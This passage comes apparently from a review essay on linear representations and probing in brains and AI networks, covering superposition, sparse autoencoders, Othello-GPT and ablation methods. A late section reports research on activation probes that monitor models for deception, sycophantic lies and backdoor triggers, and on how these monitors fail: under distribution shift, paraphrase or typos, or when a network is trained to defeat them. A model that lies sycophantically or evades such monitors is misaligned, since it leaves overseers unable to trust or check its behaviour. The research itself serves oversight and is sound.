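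By definition, the theorem covers only features that a weighted sum can recover, so it assumes much of what we want to explain. A transformer's layers also contain nonlinear parts, which could use features that no weighted sum recovers.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its final linear readout with a small nonlinear network. It reached about 95 percent accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe of the same activations reached about 20 percent. In some runs with different random starting weights, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a network with a nonlinear readout can learn a linear code but doesn't have to. If this holds more widely, brains should be under less pressure than transformers to represent features as directions. The V1 experiment in which monkeys'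 choices tracked squares and products of neural responses also supports this. Cortical areas also have no known equivalent of the residual stream, a single set of units to which every area adds its output.

The survey also describes work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that language models represented a relation linearly when the paired words often occurred together in the training text, as countries and their capitals do. They found no linear representation for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Frequent experience might have a similar effect in animals, but the study tested only language models.

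Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, make an argument about both brains and artificial networks. Suppose a few hidden variables, such as which objects are present, generate each image. Under certain conditions, a network that learns to classify the images perfectly must recover those variables up to a linear transformation. To illustrate this, they showed a vision network an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activations for the first two roughly added up to those for the third. The conditions require every variable to matter to the task and training to find the best possible solution, so neither brains nor artificial networks are likely to meet them exactly.

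Of these reasons, only weighted sums and the statistics of experience plausibly apply to both brains and artificial networks. They make it convenient to represent features as directions, but they don't require it.

### Three features in two dimensions

Two units define a space with room for only two directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more than two features in that space by letting their directions overlap, which they call superposition.

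A network with two units can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle seen from its centre. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation pattern and that feature's direction. Because the directions are not at right angles, a feature that is present also affects the readouts of the others, which is called interference. The last column shows the readouts after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

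| Features present | Readouts for 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the ReLU removes all the interference. When two are present, each readout is half its true value. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input.

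The triangle arrangement is worthwhile when features rarely occur together. The alternative is to give two features their own axes and always guess the average value for the third. If each feature is independently present in 5 percent of inputs, the total squared error averages 0.004 for the triangle and 0.048 for the alternative. If each is present in half of inputs, the error is 0.56 for the triangle and 0.25 for the alternative.

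Elhage and colleagues' trained networks behaved similarly. A network stored only as many features as it had dimensions when the features were common, but stored more when they were rare. Five equally important features, each present 5 percent of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition because they could not remove the interference.

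Larger networks have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so they are almost at right angles. Finding two concepts at right angles is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to keep them apart. Lee and colleagues note this problem with some of the evidence for the causal form.

Superposition explains why a single unit often responds to several unrelated features. In the example, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the features. This is linear mixed selectivity, which does not make XOR decodable, as nonlinear mixing can. Superposition also makes networks harder to interpret. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the resulting interference a central issue for anyone who wants to explain how a model works in general, as well as why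 it gave a particular answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

If few features are present at a time, it may be possible to recover them from the mixture. Researchers try to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on another network's activations. It works in two steps:

z = ReLU(Eh)

ĥ = Dz

Here h is an activation pattern, E and D are matrices of weights, and z is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than h. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ, plus λ times the number of nonzero entries in z. Gradient descent cannot minimise that count directly, so researchers use a smoother penalty. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

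The penalty is essential because many sets of directions could reconstruct the activations equally well, just as rotated features made encoding models ambiguous. With the penalty, the autoencoder learns the set that uses few features at a time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes the same assumption in its version of the linear representation hypothesis, which limits how many features any one input can activate.

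Sparse autoencoders descend from a model of the visual cortex. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small image patterns that could reproduce any patch of a natural photograph as a weighted sum of just a few of them. The patterns their algorithm learned were short striped patches at particular positions and orientations, much like the stimuli that V1 neurons respond to most strongly. A sparse autoencoder decomposes activations instead of images. It also estimates each weight with one weighted sum and a ReLU, whereas Olshausen and Field's algorithm searched for the best weights for each image separately.

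Researchers later applied sparse coding to word vectors. In a 2012 study that Klindt and colleagues describe, this raised the dimensions' score on an interpretability test from 46 to 92 percent. Neuroscientists have now used related autoencoders on neural recordings. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes one that separated the responses of single dopamine neurons into parts reflecting a stimulus's value and its salience.

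In language models, the best-known result is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the activation along this direction, the model wrote about the bridge. This is good evidence that the model had the direction and could use it. But the number of features an autoencoder finds is weak evidence for the strong form of the hypothesis, because the method describes everything as a sum of directions, whether or not the network represents everything that way. Autoencoder features also do not consistently outperform ordinary linear probes, according to an evaluation that Saurez and colleagues cite.

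### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-documented test of the hypothesis involves the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a move can change squares far from the new disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares in the order they were played, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization cannot explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did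 almost as well.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than probes of an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 percent.

To check whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. They concluded that the network represented the board, and that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

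Neel Nanda found another explanation while examining single neurons, some of which were active on every other move (*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*). Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and the rules are the same for both players if the discs are labelled "my disc" and "your disc" instead of "black" and "white". Linear probes worked with those labels. The table shows the range of accuracies across the eight layers, from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

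| Probe | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The first row roughly matches what we would expect from a probe that could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones but not one disc colour from the other. On average, about half of the squares are empty, so a probe that classified those correctly and assigned disc colours at random would be right about 75 percent of the time.

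Colour was hard to decode because it is an XOR of two other features. Let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's. A disc is black if t × m is +1 and white if it is −1. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe read t and m from the activations and combined them itself, which would make it another decoder that did some of the processing. A linear probe trained only on black's turns was almost perfect, and it worked fairly well on white's turns if Nanda reversed its answers. Cross-condition tests can reveal the same inverted pattern in brains.

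The interventions also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations at each layer. This produced an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the elaborate method. When they used the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average was 0.02. These are strong results because the directions came from the probes, and adding them changed the network's moves as expected from the labels.

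Other groups have found much the same. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies for the "mine" and "yours" probes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features.

However, the network's representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler methods when few squares are empty.

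### Choosing the feature

The Othello case shows that a linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong feature. Black and white are the obvious labels to a person watching the game, but using them made a linear code look nonlinear. The result also supports using the hypothesis to guide research. Before they knew of Nanda's work, Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both Othello papers, expected a truly nonlinear one.

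But if researchers may change the feature whenever a probe fails, no result can refute the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. If the network uses the neuron to calculate gravity, which depends on squared distance, then squared distance is the more natural description.

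A new label therefore needs support beyond a better probe score. "Mine" and "yours" have that support because they simplify the rules the network had to learn and because interventions based on them worked. If a researcher tried hundreds of functions until one was linearly decodable, the resulting label would have much less support.

### Circles, spirals and rings

Changing the label doesn't remove every counterexample. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. Any two numbers can be paired, so the researchers counted a feature only if no rotation could split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test if they varied independently, because they would then be two separate features.

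Researchers searched for features that need more than one dimension by grouping sparse autoencoder directions that pointed in similar ways. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many overlapping directions, so a circle shows up as a cluster. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models used these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle suits such questions because "one day later" is always the same rotation, even from Sunday to Monday, where a line would require a jump back to the start.

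Linear probes could easily miss a circular feature. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the readout along Wednesday's direction is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the rest. A cut-off of 0.8 therefore identifies Wednesday perfectly, and the same cut-off works for every other day along its own direction. A researcher with seven perfect probes might conclude that the network had seven separate features.

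*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether these circles represent anything between the seven days of the week, as the ring of head-direction activity in mice represents every direction a head can point. When the researchers moved the activations of an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B steadily around the circle, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Stating the time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, and "very rainy" had a similar effect, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activations along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving them in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

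Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Time of day might have filled the gaps between them, but it seems to have its own direction. Although this weakens the claim that the circle is continuous, it doesn't restore the strong form of the hypothesis, because the days still share a plane and are arranged in calendar order.

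Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including a spiral along which several language models represent the numbers they use in two-digit addition. If the spiral is a helix, like a coiled spring, a linear probe can estimate a number's size from its position along the axis, but representing its position around the coil takes two more dimensions.

Concentric codes, which carry information in the size of the activity rather than its direction, are further from the hypothesis. A recurrent network studied by Csordás and colleagues used such a code for the positions of items in a sequence. For example, the patterns for the first position might lie on a small circle around zero and those for the second on a larger one. Both sets average zero, so no weighted sum can separate them, but their squared distance from zero separates them perfectly.

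Adding directions together can also lose the order of the items they represent. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that if a network adds one direction for each number in a sequence, then 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 give the same total. This resembles the problem of keeping track of which gamble is on which side. One solution is to use a separate direction for each number in each position, but language would soon require an enormous set of directions, because almost any noun can be a subject or an object.

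Zhang and McCoy propose that networks combine two lists of numbers, one for the item (f) and one for its role (r), by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other:

h = f(2)⊗r(first) + f(1)⊗r(second) + f(7)⊗r(third)

A suitable weighted sum can recover the item in any position, which would explain why linear probes succeed. In tests on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences, the real activations were replaced with those computed by a fitted formula of this kind, followed by a linear transformation, and the networks almost always gave the right output. For sentences in large language models, this kind of formula explained more than 60 percent of the variance. The code is linear in the item–role pairs, but a list of directions would not show how the pairs relate to one another.

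The strong form is therefore false if "direction" means a single line. A looser version, which allows each feature to occupy a small subspace, fits the circles and spirals. The concentric code contradicts even that version, unless researchers redefine the feature to include its square.

### Do linear methods in neuroscience support the hypothesis?

One informal argument for the hypothesis is that the success of linear methods in neuroscience is evidence that deep networks are nearly linear inside. If weighted sums work well on brains, which evolved rather than being engineered, perhaps learning systems in general tend to develop linear codes.

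One problem is that linear methods can succeed on codes that are far from linear, as they do with head direction. Another is that researchers usually choose variables they expect to be able to decode.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that deep networks are nearly linear inside. Suppose also that linear methods were 95 percent likely to succeed in neuroscience if deep networks are nearly linear, and 85 percent likely if they aren't. The success of those methods then raises the probability that deep networks are nearly linear from 50 to only 53 percent.

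The argument also depends on a common cause that would give brains and networks similar codes. The best candidate is that both take weighted sums of their inputs. We already know from their design that artificial networks do this, so the evidence from brains adds little. It does make it more plausible that a system that takes weighted sums will represent some useful variables linearly. That supports the weak form, which the Othello experiments had already established more directly by changing a network's activations and predicting its moves.

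## What can a linear probe establish about an artificial network?

The Othello probes were convincing because researchers used them to change a network's moves in predictable ways. Most studies report only a probe's accuracy, so they are open to the objections neuroscientists have raised about decoding. Some of those objections matter less for an artificial network, but others apply fully.

### What is easier in a network

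Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network without noise, so poor recordings can't explain a failed probe. They can also easily add inputs that break correlations between features. To test whether a probe detects grammatical number rather than sentence length, for instance, they can write short and long sentences in both the singular and the plural. This works only if someone can label the inputs correctly, which is easy for grammar but hard when the label is whether a model is lying.

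Interventions are also more precise in artificial networks than in brains. The muscimol that Katz and colleagues injected silenced all the neurons within about 2.5 millimetres. In a network, a researcher can change one layer's activity along one direction, for one word, and then run the same input again without the change. The network doesn't learn between runs, so it can't adapt over hundreds of trials as the monkeys seemed to, but it may still compensate immediately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behaviour can survive the removal of some information because the network has a second copy or another route.

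Researchers can also make the mistake of intervening on different activations from the ones they probed. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of Mamba, a type of language model. Each Mamba block outputs two lists of numbers, and the layer's full activation pattern is their sum. A researcher might fit a probe to one list and then intervene on the sum. Jiang measured a relative difference between that list and the sum of 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end.

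Even without noise, a perfect score may be impossible, because the input may not fully determine the variable. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe's R² against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that some simple part of the input already allows, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The probe's share of the gap is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

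Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated scientific studies. The input gave each study's estimate and sampling error. To weight the studies well, the network also had to infer how much the true effect varied between them. A probe for the total weight of the studies had an R² of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data where sampling error dominated. R² fell because the data had become less informative, not because the network's representation had got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share of the gap between them was 0.63/0.81 = 0.78 on the familiar data and 0.31/0.38 = 0.82 on the new data.

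Garg also re-examined four well-known claims: that language models represent geography, an Othello board, truth, and the demographics of their users. Some held up against a baseline of what the text alone could predict, but the text largely explained the results behind the others.

### What stays the same

Correlated features remain a problem even with perfect recordings. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that learned to detect a small language model's lies about geography, then detected its lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example, here a lie, scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. (Choice probability is the same measure applied to a neuron's firing.) But the lies on every topic came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, and testing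 it on new topics can't rule this out.

The choice of labels can also mislead, as it did with Othello. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expected false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. A probe trained with these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, below the chance level of 0.5. It had probably learned to tell true from false with the labels reversed, rather than anything about honesty.

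A probe may also fail on inputs that differ only slightly from its training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tests probes trained on simple factual statements on negated versions of those statements. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on the original statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones, so they mistook true statements for false ones and vice versa. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both. One possible explanation is that the early layers represent only whether two things, such as Paris and France, go together. This association makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false, so truth is the XOR of association and negation. Monkey experiments that left out whole task conditions tested for the same kind of failure.

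### Comparing with random labels

A probe with enough adjustable weights can learn a task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this, and tried it on ELMo, an early language network:

1. Train a probe to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the network's activations.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and keep that tag wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always be an adverb.
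3. Train a probe of the same design to predict the random tags. This is the control task.
4. Subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
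| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, so making a probe linear is not enough to rule out memorisation.

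Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one ranks higher. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, which helps the probes' accuracy because many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

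Low selectivity can be misleading, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based method that was right on 74.48 percent of random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the study, though other tests suggested the opposite. A network that preserves the identity of each word supplies most of the information needed to predict random tags, whereas control tasks are based on the assumption that success on these tags comes entirely from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that combines a probe's accuracy with its complexity, which shows how easily a probe can extract a property as well as whether it can.

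High selectivity rules out only the confound that the control task was designed to test. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation pattern from a model's written reasoning would help the model if copied into an attempt to answer directly. Patterns from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore created controls by shuffling the labels among patterns from the same position. In the layers they focused on, all 50 probes outperformed their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

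### Removing a direction

A selective probe can still pick up information that the network never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by deleting the information:

1. Fit a linear probe for a property, and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Remove the part of every activation pattern h that lies along w, which leaves h − (h·w)w.
3. Fit a new probe to what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest label.
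4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure how its output changes.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language network that predicts words from the surrounding text. Before any removal, BERT got 94 percent of words right, which is high because its input included the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right afterwards | Same number of random directions removed |
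|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probes detected the starts of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, yet removing that information did not hurt the network's performance. Choice signals in LIP were similarly easy to decode, but silencing the area had little effect on choices. Across six properties, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to how much removing the property hurt performance, though six is too few to say much about probes in general.

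The comparison with random directions is essential. Removing the directions that encode grammatical relations severely reduced performance, but so did removing 738 random directions, because BERT's layers have only 768 dimensions. The evidence is much stronger for broad parts of speech, where removing random directions lowered performance by about 4 points and removing the targeted directions lowered it by 32.

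Deleting a property can also delete correlated ones. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the property back as an extra input and retrained the part of the network after the deletion. Accuracy recovered from 12.3 to 92.7 percent for detailed parts of speech, but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had probably destroyed other information too.

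The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, removing information about where phrases end lowered its score by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. Information that seems useless for one task may therefore play a small role in another.

Many researchers remove only the first probe's direction, which Jiang shows is not enough. Suppose a layer stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can recover y perfectly from the second copy. The network's performance collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy, but doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because the layer still contains it.

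Jiang found this problem in small networks that tracked a changing state, such as whether a string had contained an odd number of ones so far. After one direction was removed, a newly fitted probe was usually about as accurate as the original. On two of the tasks, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 percent. Repeated removal reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while random removal of the same size reduced it by at most 4 percent. The networks unsurprisingly needed this information, since it was the answer they had been trained to give, but the single-direction test did not detect that they needed it.

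Repeated removal can reduce linear probes to chance without removing whatever the network relies on. In one training run, the probes fell to chance after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task. In larger pretrained models, Jiang often removed the maximum of 256 directions and the probes still performed above chance.

If removing information from a layer impairs a network, that doesn't show where the network processes the information either. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would impair a network even if the network processed parts of speech several layers later. In a 12-layer model that Jiang trained to count nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but removing the probe's direction impaired the model most four layers earlier.

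### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, and tests whether the output changes as expected. If it does, then activity along v can influence behaviour, as with microstimulation in area MT. This doesn't show that the network normally relies on v, because an artificial change can have effects that ordinary activity doesn't.

The probe's direction may be the wrong one to add when steering a network. In the heartbeat example, the two channels carried s + d (signal plus heartbeat) and d. The best decoder was (1, −1), but a change in the signal moves activity along (1, 0). Suppose a later layer computes s by subtracting the second channel from the first, and takes d from the second. Adding (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged. Adding the decoder's direction raises s by 2 and lowers d by 1, so a change in behaviour might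 come from the change in d. The correction Haufe and colleagues proposed for interpreting decoder weights therefore matters for steering too.

A direction can decode well but steer the model poorly. Ying and colleagues found some directions that distinguished true from false in many domains, and others that did so in only one. Steering along the narrow directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general direction slightly reduced performance, so they suggest it may not be part of the mechanism that makes the model's outputs true.

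An intervention can change a network's output as expected without working through the feature it was meant to change. In a 2024 study cited by Jiang, Makelov and colleagues produced such a change through a pathway that is normally dormant. Activation patching copies the component along a direction from one input to another, which reduces the risk of an unnaturally large push because the network has produced that value. But the network may never produce that value in combination with the rest of the activity. Steering is most convincing when a researcher can predict its effects in detail, as with the legal moves in Othello.

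### Predicting activations from features

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) takes the encoding model directly from neuroscience and applies it to wav2vec2, a network that learns from recorded speech. Linear probes of the network's activations identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at the layer where accuracy was highest. These scores measure only whether the information is available, and the two tasks differ in their labels, chance levels and difficulty, so the higher score for speakers does not show that the network represents speakers more strongly than sounds.

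Their encoding probe uses ridge regression to predict the activations from several sets of features at once: acoustic measurements such as pitch, speech sounds, speaker identity, grammatical structure and word meanings. They calculate the unexplained variance, 1 − R², on held-out data, then leave out one set of features, refit the model and measure how much it rises. Suppose the unexplained variance is 0.40 with all the features, 0.45 without speech sounds and 0.42 without speaker identity. Speech sounds contribute 0.05 and speaker identity 0.02, and these numbers are comparable because every regression predicts the same activations.

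In the original network, acoustic measurements and speech sounds both contributed more than the speaker's identity, even though the speaker was easier to decode. The same was true after further training to transcribe speech, which also reduced the speaker's contribution.

Training the network to identify speakers reversed the order. In the last few layers, omitting the speaker left almost all of the variance unexplained, while omitting the sounds or the acoustic measurements made hardly any difference. A decoder could still identify speech sounds from these layers well above the baseline. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, activity in these layers was sensitive to speech sounds but not specific to them.

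The encoding probe also helps separate the contributions of correlated features. A decoder for grammatical categories might rely on word identity, since many words belong to only one category. In both BERT and the speech networks, leaving out the grammatical features increased the unexplained variance even when the word features remained. Word meanings contributed more than grammar, but they did not account for all of grammar's contribution.

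Each of these contributions measures what a set of features adds to all the others, so if two sets carry the same information, leaving out either one makes no difference and both look unimportant. A set's contribution also depends on its size. Shen and colleagues described each word's meaning with 100 numbers and the acoustics with 25. When they compressed the word features to 25 numbers, they kept only about 57 percent of their contribution, and with 10 numbers they kept 29 percent. Comparing one set of features across networks is therefore safer than ranking different sets within one network.

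Variance does not measure importance either, as Lampinen and colleagues showed with their network that computed an easy feature and a hard one. Speech sounds might likewise matter to the speaker-identification network even though they account for very little of the variance, and only an intervention could show whether they do.

### Truth, deception and harmful requests

Developers want to monitor conversations with probes because probes are inexpensive. A probe reads activations the model already computes, so it adds little to the cost of running the model, whereas checking every conversation with an equally capable model could double that cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). It is hard, however, to build a probe that works on conversations unlike those in its training data, as a monitor must.

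Ying and colleagues tested truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind of statement worked well on the others. The researchers then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted it as a lie. The probes performed close to chance on these lies.

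*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for deception. The probes were trained on honest and deceptive examples that had identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them. They did well on new data with the same design, but much worse on role-playing scenarios where the answers themselves were deceptive.

| Source | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, same kind of data | AUROC, new kind |
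|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | True and false statements | Sycophantic lies | Over 0.95 | About 0.55 |
| *Probing and Steering* | Instructed deception | Similar deception from another dataset | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| *Probing and Steering* | Instructed deception | Deceptive role-playing | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| *Testing the Limits* (early layers) | Plain statements | Negated statements | Near 1 | Near 0 |

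The figures in *Probing and Steering* come from the best of five probes on each test. Another group's probe of a larger model scored 0.964 on the role-playing data, so model size may matter.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on a single domain fail to find it. Their result shows that one direction can work for many domains, but not that it would work in a new one, because the probe had been trained on every domain in the test.

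They could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new domain. Their comparison gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary. It is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' outputs on those data, which makes the close fit less surprising. The ordinary angle between the directions predicted transfer much less accurately (R² = 0.56), which suggests that the angle alone is not a reliable way to judge whether two probes have found the same feature.

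The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant seems to make transfer harder. Truth probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

Some probes generalise from unlikely training data. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction detected when a hidden trigger would make a model misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. However, researchers had deliberately trained this behaviour into the model, and it changed the activations so much that many other directions could also have detected it.

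A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor, because a monitor needs a threshold. Suppose harmful requests on three topics score 3, 6 and 9, and harmless requests on the same topics score 2, 5 and 8. The harmful request scores higher on each topic, but a threshold that catches all three harmful requests also blocks two harmless ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a probe of a Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The probe's threshold had been chosen on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests. Harmless requests can resemble harmful ones when, for instance, security researchers ask about attacks, which they often have legitimate reasons to do.

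Probes used in products can also fail on inputs that differ from their training data. The Gemini study found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and explored four ways to reduce the drop in performance. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether probes transfer to other deployed systems. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that more varied training data help, and cites evidence that paraphrases and typing errors can disrupt truth probes. A network can also be trained so that a probe fails.

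### Sparse autoencoders against probes

If sparse autoencoders recover a network's own features, probes fitted to their outputs should outperform probes fitted to raw activations, especially when training data are scarce or the test data differ from the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they fitted a linear probe to only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

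To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods on validation data and applies the best one to the test data. They measured how much this researcher would gain by adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods. With plenty of balanced training data, the researcher would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Adding autoencoder probes did not meaningfully help with scarce or unbalanced data either, and ordinary linear probes did better than autoencoder probes when some of the training labels were wrong.

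The autoencoder probes often generalised worse as well. For example, a single autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it responded mainly to the English words. Labelling the feature something like "mentions of living rooms" would have hidden this limitation.

Autoencoder probes can look better than they are when they are compared with weak baselines. They beat ordinary probes on 19.6 percent of tasks when they could use a whole passage and the ordinary probes could use only its last token (a word or part of one). This fell to 8.7 percent against a better ordinary probe that also used the whole passage. Gallifant and colleagues had reported an advantage for autoencoders on safety-related data, but Kantamneni and colleagues note that the study compared them only with single-token probes.

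Autoencoder features did help the researchers notice problems with their data. One feature that seemed to distinguish AI-written from human text responded mostly to punctuation, and the AI-written examples more often ended in a full stop. Another feature conflicted with the labels in a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and further checks suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. An ordinary probe could have revealed both problems, but the readable descriptions of autoencoder features made them easier to investigate.

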